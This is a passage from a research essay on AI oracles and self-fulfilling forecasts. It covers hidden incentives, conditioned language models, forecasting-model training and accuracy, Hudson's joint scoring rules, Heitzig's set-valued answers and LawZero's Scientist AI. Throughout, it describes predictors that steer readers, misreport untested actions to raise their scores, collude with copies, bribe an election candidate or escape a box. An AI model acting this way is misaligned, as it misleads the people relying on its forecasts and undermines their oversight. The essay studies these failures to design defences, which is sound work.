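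Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already tested the selection route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. To find out when incentives stay hidden, they built tests so simple that a learner would very likely act on any incentive that reached it.

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. That prediction raises the expected squared error on the second number by at least 0.25. A learner fails the test if it accepts this larger error now to get a smaller error later.

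The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has responded to an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

Ordinary gradient-based learners almost never failed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They didn't change the measure of performance, but learners now often failed, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent. These results support Ofer's suspicion about evolutionary methods.

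One learner failed even without any such selection. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the reward for each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore the future. Because it usually repeats its last move, cooperating mostly brings a reward of 0 and defecting mostly brings −0.5. It therefore rates cooperation about as highly as defection, even though defecting always gives a higher reward at the current step.

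To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its steering went to another learner. This brought failures close to the normal level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The method didn't work well in their simulated news service, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and could also drive readers away. Population-based training improved accuracy faster there, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among learners that were more than 60% accurate, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

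The experiments are good evidence that an added layer of selection can expose a hidden incentive. But these learners were tiny and none could reason about people, so we can infer little from them about a model that can work out for itself how readers will respond.

### Language models as predictors

A large language model first learns to predict text, so developers could try to use it as an oracle by choosing what it predicts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine this idea in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare the training text to the view from a set of cameras pointed at the world. A prompt describes something the cameras have seen, and the model predicts what they will see next.

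Hubinger and colleagues mainly recommend having the model predict useful work by humans in a world without powerful AI. For example, people might describe a research project and ask for the report that the researchers would have written a year later. The details of the prompt matter. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a title describing a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, it produced what at least looked like a real attempt.

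They fear that a request for very impressive work could backfire. If the most likely author of a brilliant report is an AI, the model may predict what that AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. So they advise people never to ask for more than the model can do, because doing so increases the danger without improving the answer.

Training on past data gives a model no incentive to account for the influence of its own predictions, but the data also contain no cases that would teach it to ignore that influence. The data do include forecasts by people and earlier models, along with people's reasoning about how such forecasts change events, and a model could apply that reasoning to its own forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might then make self-fulfilling prophecies that favour very predictable worlds. Such worlds are not generally good, because dead people are easier to predict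 than living ones.

Readers' reactions might limit the damage. Rubi and Johannes expect most self-fulfilling forecasts to look good to the people who receive them, because people who foresee a bad result will usually avoid causing it. Hubinger and colleagues are less reassured, because avoiding results that look bad gives the model an incentive to find futures that only look good, and people judge the distant future badly. People may also cause a bad result together even when each acts sensibly, as when investors read that a market will fall and all sell their shares.

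One of three remedies that Hubinger and colleagues consider is to ask about a world in which people ignore the forecast because of a random number generator's result. But the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the generator, and other AI systems might still be predicting its output. They conclude that the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI. That world is harder to make plausible to a model trained on text from 2026, because so much of that text mentions AI.

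Asking only about the past keeps the model from directly influencing what it predicts, but the model may know that it exists and describe a past that leads to its own creation. The third remedy is consequence-blindness, which they liked in principle but didn't know how to produce. They still thought that carefully chosen prompts were the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, partly because prediction is a simple goal to train for.

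### How current forecasting models learn

Recent forecasting models don't follow this recommendation. Developers train them to give their own probabilities instead of predicting what a human expert would write. Most of these models learn from questions whose answers are already known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to generate such questions in bulk from daily news. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same approach to build a comparison set of 52,183 questions from news outlets in India, Ireland and the United States, with answers dated between August 2025 and February 2026.

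*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a language model with 32 billion parameters to forecast events. The model writes four lines of reasoning about an event, each ending with a probability p. Each forecast scores log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that scores above the group's average. If the event happened and the four forecasts were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they score −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22. The average is −0.81, so training makes the reasoning behind 0.6 and 0.8 more likely and the rest less likely.

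This is reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for steering outcomes when its forecasts are public. It doesn't here because the model's forecasts had no effect on the events, so the protection comes from the data rather than the learning method. If a company used the same method on forecasts its customers had already read, training could reward the model for influencing those customers.

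In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model makes its predictions before the events happen. At eight each evening, the system collects questions that should have answers the next day and records the model's predictions. It later looks up the results, discards questions it can't settle, and trains the model on the rest. If nobody acts on the predictions in the meantime, this has the same effect as erasing every prediction. That protection would disappear if the operator published the predictions or traded on them before the results were known.

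In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search for evidence published before each question's cutoff date. Training improved the model's calibration (how closely its probabilities matched actual frequencies) by 30% to 40% and reduced its average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, its error was 0.254, slightly lower than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

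Polymarket's prices are public forecasts that people read and react to. A model trained on Polymarket questions may therefore learn from outcomes that those forecasts helped to cause, though never from ones its own forecasts influenced. This doesn't reward the model for steering, but it could teach the model something about how people respond to forecasts, which it would need to know in order to steer.

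### How accurate they are

By late 2026 the best forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters. In its regular tournaments, Metaculus compares a team of ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then narrowed to 0.26 points. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human.

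The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. It found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute acknowledged that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to this, comparing it to a race that the human runners left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

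ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for some questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August reliably beat that price once the number of comparisons was taken into account, and that 442 did worse. Some of the apparent skill on those questions could therefore come from staying close to a number that people had already produced. An oracle that copied a public price would have little new influence on its readers, but it would also tell them little they didn't know.

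### Whether they steer

These accuracy results can't show whether a model would steer its readers, because a predictor that steers can score better than one that doesn't, as in the intensive care example. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Hudson did test for steering, but in toy settings with small learners.

A simple test would be to describe the bank to a forecasting model, including how its depositors react, and say that a newspaper will print the forecast. An answer near 0.227 would suggest honest prediction of the real world, 0.125 would suggest that the model ignores its forecast's influence, and 0 would be a warning sign. The test would show only what the model does when someone tells it how depositors react. A capable model might also recognise the test and answer differently in ordinary use.

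Testing a deployed oracle by randomly withholding some of its forecasts would be harder. If publication raised the chance of an event from 30% to 32%, researchers would need about 8,400 published forecasts and as many withheld ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 297 questions scored in the spring Metaculus tournament.

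## Asking what each possible action would lead to, with competing predictors

The forecasters discussed so far had to either predict how readers would react or ignore their reaction. Readers can avoid both by specifying their reaction in the question. For example, a regulator can ask how likely a bank is to fail if the regulator lends it money, arranges a sale or does nothing, rather than just how likely it is to fail. The answers are conditional predictions, one for each action a.

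In the formula for the reader channel, the prediction p affects the outcome only through P(a | p), the chance that the reader takes each action. Once the question fixes the action, only P(o | a) is left, which doesn't depend on p. The prediction then can't fulfil or defeat itself, so the predictor doesn't need to find a fixed point. The counterfactual oracle answers one such question, where the action is whatever people do when they see no answer.

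### Predictions that nobody can check

The regulator can take only one action, so only one of the predictions can be tested. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a predictor can exploit this. In their example, as Hudson recounts it, one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. Suppose these are two plans for rescuing the bank, and the regulator always picks the one that looks better. The predictor earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

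If the predictor is honest, the regulator picks plan 1, and the expected score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it instead gives plan 1 only a 0.2 chance of success and tells the truth about plan 2, the regulator picks plan 2. The expected score is then

$$0.25\log 0.25 + 0.75\log 0.75 \approx -0.56,$$

which is better. The bank's chance of survival has halved, and nobody will discover the lie, because nobody will try plan 1.

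The same problem arises under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, not only the logarithmic one. An honest forecast of 50% has the lowest expected score under such a rule, so the predictor gains by understating the chances of a plan that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single predictor will reveal the best action. A symmetric rule is one that doesn't depend on which outcomes people want.

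The same problem arises in the earlier intensive care example, where extra care cuts the chance of death from 90% to 20%. A patient's outcome is easier to predict without the extra care, so the best-scoring pair of answers is a 90% chance of death without it and a higher chance with it. Those answers lead the unit to withhold the care.

Designers could drop the symmetry and reward the predictor for good outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payments that lead an expert to recommend the best action and predict its result honestly. But somebody then has to specify how good each outcome is, and Hudson points out that the outcome might change the decision maker's values or ability to report them. Rewarding good outcomes also gives the oracle a stake in what happens, which people hoped to avoid by building a predictor.

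### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), found a remedy that keeps the symmetry. The decision maker chooses at random, giving each action a probability d(a), and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. The expected score is then

$$\sum_a d(a)\,\frac{s(p_a, q_a)}{d(a)} = \sum_a s(p_a, q_a),$$

where s(p_a, q_a) is the ordinary expected score for predicting p_a when the truth is q_a. The probabilities d(a) cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them and does best by being honest about every action. If the regulator picks plan 1 with probability 0.99 and plan 2 with probability 0.01, plan 2's score counts a hundred times over on the rare occasions when the regulator tries it.

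The drawback is that every action needs some chance of being the one taken, however bad it looks. Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about all the actions is otherwise impossible in their setting. The largest possible payout also grows without limit as the probability of the least likely action shrinks. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action if a random number generator selects it, and may not know the exact probability that they'll choose each action. Training an AI this way would also take enormous amounts of data if some actions were very rare.

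### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to question two or more predictors and subtract the others' average score from each one's own. With two predictors, the first one's expected score after action a is

$$S_1 = s(p_{1,a}, q_a) - s(p_{2,a}, q_a).$$

The predictability of an action's result affects both terms equally, so neither predictor gains by favoring actions with more predictable or less predictable results. Each predictor can improve its score only by being more accurate about the action taken.

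The regulator also needs a rule for handling disagreements. In the version Hudson proves first, the regulator believes the more favourable prediction for each action. With the two rescue plans and two predictors who both know the truth, the expected scores are:

| Reports | Plan taken | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives plan 1 only 0.2, B is honest | 1 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
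| Both give plan 1 only 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives plan 2 a chance of 0.6, B is honest | 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both give plan 2 a chance of 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When both predictors make plan 1 look worse than it is, either can report honestly instead. The regulator then picks plan 1, and the honest predictor gains 0.22. When both make plan 2 look better than it is, either can gain 0.25 by reporting honestly on it, and the regulator's choice stays the same. So neither shared lie is an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

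The general proof works the same way. An honest predictor never has a negative expected score, and the scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor has an expected score of exactly zero. If the predictors had misled the decision maker about which action was best, at least one of them could raise its expected score above zero by predicting honestly. So in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer with full information, and the predictions for that action are honest.

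Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of relative scoring works for every set of preferences, though a rule may add an amount that depends solely on the rivals' predictions. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, his longer account of the work, limits the result to rules that already reward honesty about whichever action is taken, because designers could always change scores in situations that never arise in equilibrium. Under either version, developers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

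Few regulators would ignore the less favourable of the two predictions, but averaging them also works for anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more predictors, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may be unable to shift the average enough. Picking one predictor at random and believing its prediction works with any number of predictors.

### The simulation

Hudson tested joint scoring in the toy simulation mentioned earlier, where training counted each prediction's effect on the decision maker's choice and so rewarded steering. The simulation had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The decision maker had random preferences and favoured the actions that looked best.

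One network trained alone, and another competed with a frozen copy of itself. A third version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from one network and score them against each other.

The network trained alone learned to steer, and so became the most accurate about the actions taken. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision maker did better.

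The single network's dishonesty was self-reinforcing. The less accurate its prediction for an action was, the more it gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action, and the less it gained by correcting the prediction.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision maker's choice and tried to train them to stop. One method left their effect on that choice out of the calculation, as training on historical data does. Competing with a frozen copy produced nearly the same result, as expected, because the reward for changing the choice is multiplied by the difference between the two scores, which is zero for identical copies. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and more completely than leaving out the effect did, and the decision maker ended up better off. Its advantage over the frozen copy was not statistically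 significant.

The simulation is a fair check that the incentives work as the theory predicts, but it provides little evidence about a system that can plan. The simulated decision maker also had some chance of choosing every action, which makes honesty easier to reward, though Hudson found no major change when it could choose only from the better half of the actions. He regards the theorems as the main result because they are meant for systems that behave more like agents than current models do. In November 2026 he was raising money for Principled Agents, the nonprofit he founded to continue this kind of research. His former co-author Johannes Treutlein recommended funding it but advised him to try his ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks.

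### Predictors that know different things

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose predictor B has no information and gives 0.5 for both rescue plans, while the regulator averages the predictions. If predictor A reports the true probabilities, the regulator picks plan 1, and A scores zero. If A gives plan 1 a chance of only 0.2, the average for plan 1 falls to 0.35, below plan 2's 0.375. The regulator then picks plan 2, and A scores −0.56 + 0.69 = 0.13. B's score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it doesn't remove A's incentive to tell the original lie.

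A predictor therefore has an incentive to steer the decision maker toward whichever action its rival understands worst. Chen and colleagues describe the same incentive in a market where experts bet on which of two developers, A and B, would finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, and the manager will hire whoever has the higher figure. An expert who knows that A's chance is really 70% earns nothing for correcting A's figure if the manager hires B, so the expert can profit by pushing B's figure below 70% to get A hired.

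Hudson spent a significant part of the project looking for a rule that works when predictors have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that if the regulator picks a plan, the other predictor must have forecast a fairly good outcome for it, so each predictor has a reason to report what it would believe after learning that. He conjectures that predictors could converge on their best shared estimate by announcing predictions repeatedly, but hasn't ruled out that they would mislead one another in the early rounds. He also suggests that equally capable models might have such similar information that manipulation wouldn't be worthwhile, although he doesn't expect this to hold for very powerful models.

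### Copies and collusion

Using two copies of one model ensures that both have the same information. It also takes less compute than training a second model, which Hudson avoided by using dropout, as described in Manifund's record of the project, *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*.

Copies create another problem if they know they are copies. A predictor that treats its rival's answer as fixed has a reason to be honest, but one that expects its copy to give the same answer it does also expects a score of zero for every possible report, so it has no reason to be honest. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* therefore requires the predictors to follow causal decision theory, under which an agent counts only the effects its own choice causes. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a trained model reasons this way and keeps doing so.

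Collusion to raise scores is less of a worry here than with the oracles that each wrote half of a message, because no agreement can raise both predictors' scores at once. But predictors that also have other goals, such as getting out of the box, could still help each other achieve them. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats preventing collusion and defining what makes two AI models independent as open problems.

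This approach also requires that the predictors affect the world only through people who read their predictions. In a discussion of Hudson's work, a reader imagined a predictor that bribes the leading candidate in an election to drop out and then bets on the other one. Its rival would not expect this, so the change would not affect both scores equally. Hudson replied that predictive models can by default only make predictions, which is true only while nothing else connects them to the world.

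### Answers about the roads not taken

Joint scoring doesn't reward false predictions about actions that people reject, but it does little to discourage them. A very large error is risky. If plan 2's true chance is 0.25 and predictor B puts it near zero, predictor A can put it slightly above 0.5, get the regulator to pick the plan, and lose less than B does. With logarithmic scores, B avoids this risk by giving plan 2 a chance of at least about 0.08, so its prediction could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.5. With squared error, even a prediction of zero would be safe.

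This hardly matters to a regulator who only wants to pick the right plan. It matters more if developers use the predictions to train another AI, because that AI would learn from false predictions about what its rejected actions would have done.

One way to make the predictors honest about every action is to take an action they disagree on whenever one exists. This works perfectly in theory, but with the slightest noise in the predictions it amounts to choosing at random. A more practical method is to randomise only among the actions that look acceptable. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions, the predictors are then honest about every action that has a chance of being chosen, and the decision maker gives each action the same probability as they would with full information. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one never requires the regulator to risk a plan that looks catastrophic.

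### Listing the actions and the outcomes

Conditional predictions remove the influence of an announcement only if the listed actions are specific enough. Hudson's example is a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The predictor can still affect which dish they order, perhaps by forecasting a disappointing meal so that they choose something cheap. The regulator has the same problem if "lend the bank money" doesn't specify the amount, because a gloomy prediction might lead to a smaller loan.

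More detail makes the list longer, but people don't have to compare every pair of actions. They can split the list in half, ask what would happen if they later chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. With 1,024 actions this takes ten comparisons. Hudson shows that one comparison can be enough if another predictor first names the action the person will end up choosing, and the person then compares that action with "anything else". These counts leave out the work of making the predictions, and somebody still has to describe the full set of options.

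The outcomes need listing too. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace some software. The four possible results are worth 10, 9, 5 (a minor failure) and 0 (a major failure). The old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new software 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. But if the prediction combines the two kinds of success and the two kinds of failure, and the manager treats the results within each group as equally likely, the old software appears to be worth 7.4 and the new software 7.75. The manager then replaces the software, even though every probability in the prediction was correct.

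Hudson and colleagues also use competition to choose how to group outcomes. One predictor proposes a simple grouping, and another may split the groups further. If the split changes the decision, the second predictor gains at the first one's expense. The first therefore does best by proposing the simplest grouping for which further detail would not change the decision. This partly solves the problem of choosing which few true statements to show a decision-maker, but it again assumes that both predictors have the same beliefs.

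Conditional predictions suit a single decision maker better than a large audience. When a million depositors read a forecast, no one person chooses the action, and nobody could list every combination of actions the depositors might take. For such public forecasts, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* offers what Hudson calls a second-best solution. The public and a rival predictor see one predictor's forecast, while the rival's own forecast stays hidden until the outcome is known.

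In the earlier example of the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a lone forecaster scored best by announcing 0. A rival that saw this announcement would predict the true chance, 0.2, and win. To avoid losing, the first forecaster has to announce the fixed point, 0.4. This depends on everyone knowing beforehand whose forecast will be published. Hudson shows that if the published forecast is chosen at random, then for almost any fixed point there is a reaction function under which the predictors would abandon it.

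When there are several fixed points, the competing predictors have no incentive to favor any of them. In the bank example, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, neither predictor gains by causing or preventing a run, but the first still has to announce a number.

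## Answering with a range instead of a number

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, an oracle that must give one number has to choose among them. Heitzig warned that a capable system could learn to exploit that choice, and in 2026 proposed that the oracle announce a set of probabilities instead. Its answers would still influence readers, but fixing in advance which set it must announce is meant to keep the oracle from choosing where that influence leads.

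Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely their startup is to succeed. Encouraging answers make success likelier, and discouraging ones make it less likely. After a forecast of p, the chance of success is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{25}{12}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.8)(p-0.9)\left(p+\tfrac13\right),$$

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each correct once announced. An oracle that announces 0.1 probably finishes the company, and one that announces 0.9 probably saves it.

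If the founder gets no answer, the chance of success is 0.4. A counterfactual oracle would therefore announce 0.4, but hearing this lowers the chance to 0.31. For this reason, Heitzig says that such answers describe the wrong world.

### When a set counts as correct

Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. If C contains one number, this is the reaction function above. The empty set ∅ stands for no answer, so f(∅) = 0.4. For wider answers, Heitzig imagines a founder who reacts to the midpoint m but is unsettled by a wide range, which pulls the result back towards 0.4. If w is the width of the range,

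$$f(C) = (1-0.6w)\,f(m) + 0.6w \times 0.4.$$

The natural requirement is that f(C), the probability that results from announcing the range C, lies in C. If the oracle announces "0.1 to 0.9", the founder's chance becomes about 0.41, which is inside the range, and the oracle doesn't have to pick one of the three self-fulfilling numbers.

But this requirement is too weak. The range from 0 to 1 meets it for any question. In the founder's case, 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone also meet it, so the oracle can still choose which answer to give. A range can also meet the requirement and then fail because the founder takes only part of it seriously. After an answer of "0.3 to 0.9", the chance is 0.49 if the founder considers the whole range, but only 0.22, which is outside the range, if the founder is gloomy and fixes on 0.3.

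People read ranges selectively. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) describe a study in which Americans read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in one person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. In another study, people's prior beliefs about global warming affected which parts of a range they considered likely. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that a graph of the probabilities within the range reduced this effect. An oracle can't use that remedy, because by drawing such a graph it would again be choosing which self-fulfilling number to favour.

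Heitzig's stronger condition covers selective readers:

$$C = \{\,f(C') : C' \subseteq C\,\}.$$

A reader might fix on any part of an answer C, including all of it or none of it, and each part would lead to some chance of success. For C to pass the check, these chances must together make up exactly the set C. This means that no part of C leads to a chance outside it, and every number in C results from some part of it.

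The range from 0 to 1 now fails, since no announcement can push this startup's chance above 0.95. The answer 0.9 alone also fails, because a founder who ignores it has a chance of 0.4, which isn't in the set. Every acceptable answer must include the baseline f(∅), because the empty set is a subset of every set.

### Building the answer up from nothing

Several sets may still satisfy the condition, so Heitzig requires the oracle to announce the smallest. Write F(C) for the right-hand side of the condition, the set of all reactions to parts of C. A program can look for the smallest solution by starting from the empty answer and applying F repeatedly:

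- The only part of ∅ is ∅ itself, so the first step gives {0.4}.
- The parts of {0.4} are ∅ and {0.4}, which lead to 0.4 and 0.31.
- The parts of {0.31, 0.4} are ∅, each number alone, and both together. They lead to 0.4, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.27.

Each step keeps the earlier numbers and may add more. Here the new numbers work their way down towards 0.1.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution, one contained in every other solution. It applies to any rule that never gives a smaller output for a larger input, provided the objects are ordered so that every collection of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets ordered by inclusion have this property, with unions and intersections as the bounds. F never shrinks when C grows, because a larger set has all the parts of the smaller one, so the theorem applies to it.

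This argument works for any f, whereas the proof that a single correct forecast exists needed f to be continuous. In an earlier example, an event had probability 0.7 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.3 after any other forecast, so no single number was correct. Suppose the baseline is 0.7 and readers who see two numbers react to their average. The set {0.3, 0.7} then satisfies the condition, since every subset of it leads to a probability of 0.3 or 0.7.

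The theorem doesn't guarantee that the repeated steps ever reach a solution. In the startup example, the numbers get closer to 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which contain the limits of any sequences inside them. He then proves that the steps converge to the smallest closed solution if a small change in the announced set causes only a small change in the reaction. When readers don't react, the answer is a single number, the ordinary probability.

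For the unsettled founder, the smallest solution consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and isolated points above it, up to 0.40. An oracle could hardly report such a set, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be a single interval.

### From the baseline to the equilibrium

With intervals, the smallest answer runs from the baseline to the fixed point that a forecaster would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing the latest result. This holds if the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and if announcing a range never leads to a result outside the span of results that the individual numbers in it would cause. Heitzig calls the second condition "no overshoot".

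For the bank with reaction function 0.125 + 0.45p, this gives the interval from 0.125 to 0.227. The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the upper end is the forecast that is correct once published.

For the startup, repeated announcements starting at 0.4 give 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and eventually settle at 0.1. A founder who meets both conditions therefore gets the answer "0.1 to 0.4". The unsettled founder breaks the no-overshoot condition, though their smallest interval happens to be the same.

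The answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is below 0.8. With repeated forecasting, forecasts that start just below 0.8 fall to 0.1, and those that start just above it rise to 0.9. Heitzig considers the omission correct, since a founder who starts at 0.4 won't reach the optimistic outcomes by asking repeatedly.

The rule is sensitive to the baseline. With a baseline of 0.79 the answer would be 0.1 to 0.79, and with a baseline of 0.81 it would be 0.81 to 0.9, so two nearly identical startups would get answers that don't overlap. Extending the interval to the nearest stable fixed point instead would only move the jump to a different baseline, and it would give some wrong answers. From a baseline of 0.6 the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, so the announced range would be 0.6 to 0.9, but a founder who fixed on 0.6 would have a chance of 0.54.

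Heitzig's even-handed variant avoids this dependence by starting from the baseline and every self-fulfilling number, here 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The smallest solution containing all of them is the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

### A neutral rule with unequal effects

Neither variant's rule depends on anyone's preferences, but the variant that gives the narrower range leaves the founder worse off. The no-overshoot condition alone implies that a founder who hears "0.1 to 0.4" has a chance between 0.1 and 0.31, compared with 0.4 if the oracle had given no answer. Heitzig's unsettled founder has a chance of about 0.22 after that answer and 0.41 after "0.1 to 0.9".

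Heitzig calls the choice between the variants a real modelling decision and leaves it open. Designers who choose once, for all questions, give the oracle nothing to exploit. If they choose separately for each question, they can often foresee which outcome their choice will favour, and an oracle that advises them could influence that choice.

The even-handed answer does less damage partly because it gives the founder less information. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, point out that a set of probabilities can make it impossible to rank two options, because each is better under some of the probabilities. Suppose success is worth $10 million to the founder, failure is worth nothing, and a rival offers $5 million for the company. If the chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.4, keeping the company is worth $1 million to $4 million, so the founder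 should sell. If it is between 0.1 and 0.9, keeping the company is worth $1 million to $9 million, and the founder can't tell from the range whether selling is better.

A founder can use their own rule to decide which value in the range to act on, but that rule may then determine the outcome. Someone who always plans for the worst case will treat either range as a forecast of 0.1, which will come true. Someone who plans for the best case will reach 0.9 after the wider answer and only 0.31 after the narrower one. Heitzig has taken the choice of outcome away from the oracle, but with the wider answer much of it passes to the reader. That seems reasonable for a founder, but it is more worrying for a bank's depositors, who could cause a run by planning for one.

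The no-overshoot condition is also doubtful for real people. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment in which students imagined they didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam. They were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew their result, and were willing to pay to postpone the decision. A founder might likewise stop hiring until the forecast becomes clearer, though neither a good forecast nor a bad one would have made them stop. The smallest solution still exists in such cases, but it may no longer run from the baseline to an equilibrium.

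### Reactions to answers nobody has given

To apply the rule, the oracle has to predict how readers would react to many answers it will never announce. If it rounds to whole percentage points, there are 5,151 possible intervals, including single numbers. If the two conditions hold, the oracle only has to consider a short sequence of single numbers, but someone has to establish that they do.

Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the probability of the event after any hypothetical announcement, and having a separate program use those predictions to find the answer. This split suits the Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which requires explicit, audited criteria for choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. It also avoids having to score sets, because the network reports only single probabilities,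 for which an ordinary proper scoring rule works. Singh and colleagues review several proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can reward honest reporting of a set of beliefs, and get round them by randomising how the decision maker will combine the probabilities.

However, each question produces an outcome only for the answer that the oracle announced. Heitzig lists estimating how people would have reacted to the other answers as an open problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a similar problem, where a model affects people's behaviour but its developers see outcomes for only some of them. They show that retraining on the observed cases alone can go wrong, and that the usual guarantees that it will settle at a stable model may not hold. They propose planning for the worst case within known bounds on the missing outcomes, which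 keeps the result within a limited distance of the correct one.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives another reason to expect difficulty. It studies a different kind of set, which should contain the actual outcome a chosen share of the time, and uses a number L to measure how strongly people react. When L is below 1, learning such sets takes roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would if people didn't react, or about 100 times when L is 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee that the sets are both reliable and informative. The result doesn't carry over directly to Heitzig's sets, but questions with several fixed points also involve a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so reactions may be hardest to learn for the questions that need the rule.

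Errors in these predictions can also bring back the influence that the rule was meant to remove. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that announcing 0.4 would raise the startup's chance to 0.85, and is right about everything else. A program that uses the shortcut for intervals will then go from 0.4 to 0.85 to 0.9, and announce "0.4 to 0.9" instead of "0.1 to 0.4". The unsettled founder's chance after this answer is about 0.55, well inside the range, so the records wouldn't reveal the error. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't reward this error, but it can't correct it unless the oracle announces 0.4 by itself to some founders and the outcomes are recorded. Those founders would receive a forecast that becomes wrong as soon as they hear it.

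## Scientist AI: training the predictor so that it has no stake in the outcome

Heitzig's rule suits Scientist AI, a system that LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award in 2018, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* He and several co-authors had proposed the design earlier that year.

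Armstrong meant his bunker to hold a finished machine that might already have the goal of escaping. Bengio and colleagues also start with a box, but they want to train the predictor inside it to be what they call disinterested, so that it never forms preferences about the world outside.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces agency to intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). A box limits only the affordances. LawZero wants to limit goal-directedness as well, while keeping the intelligence, so that a leak in the box would matter less.

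### Recording who said what

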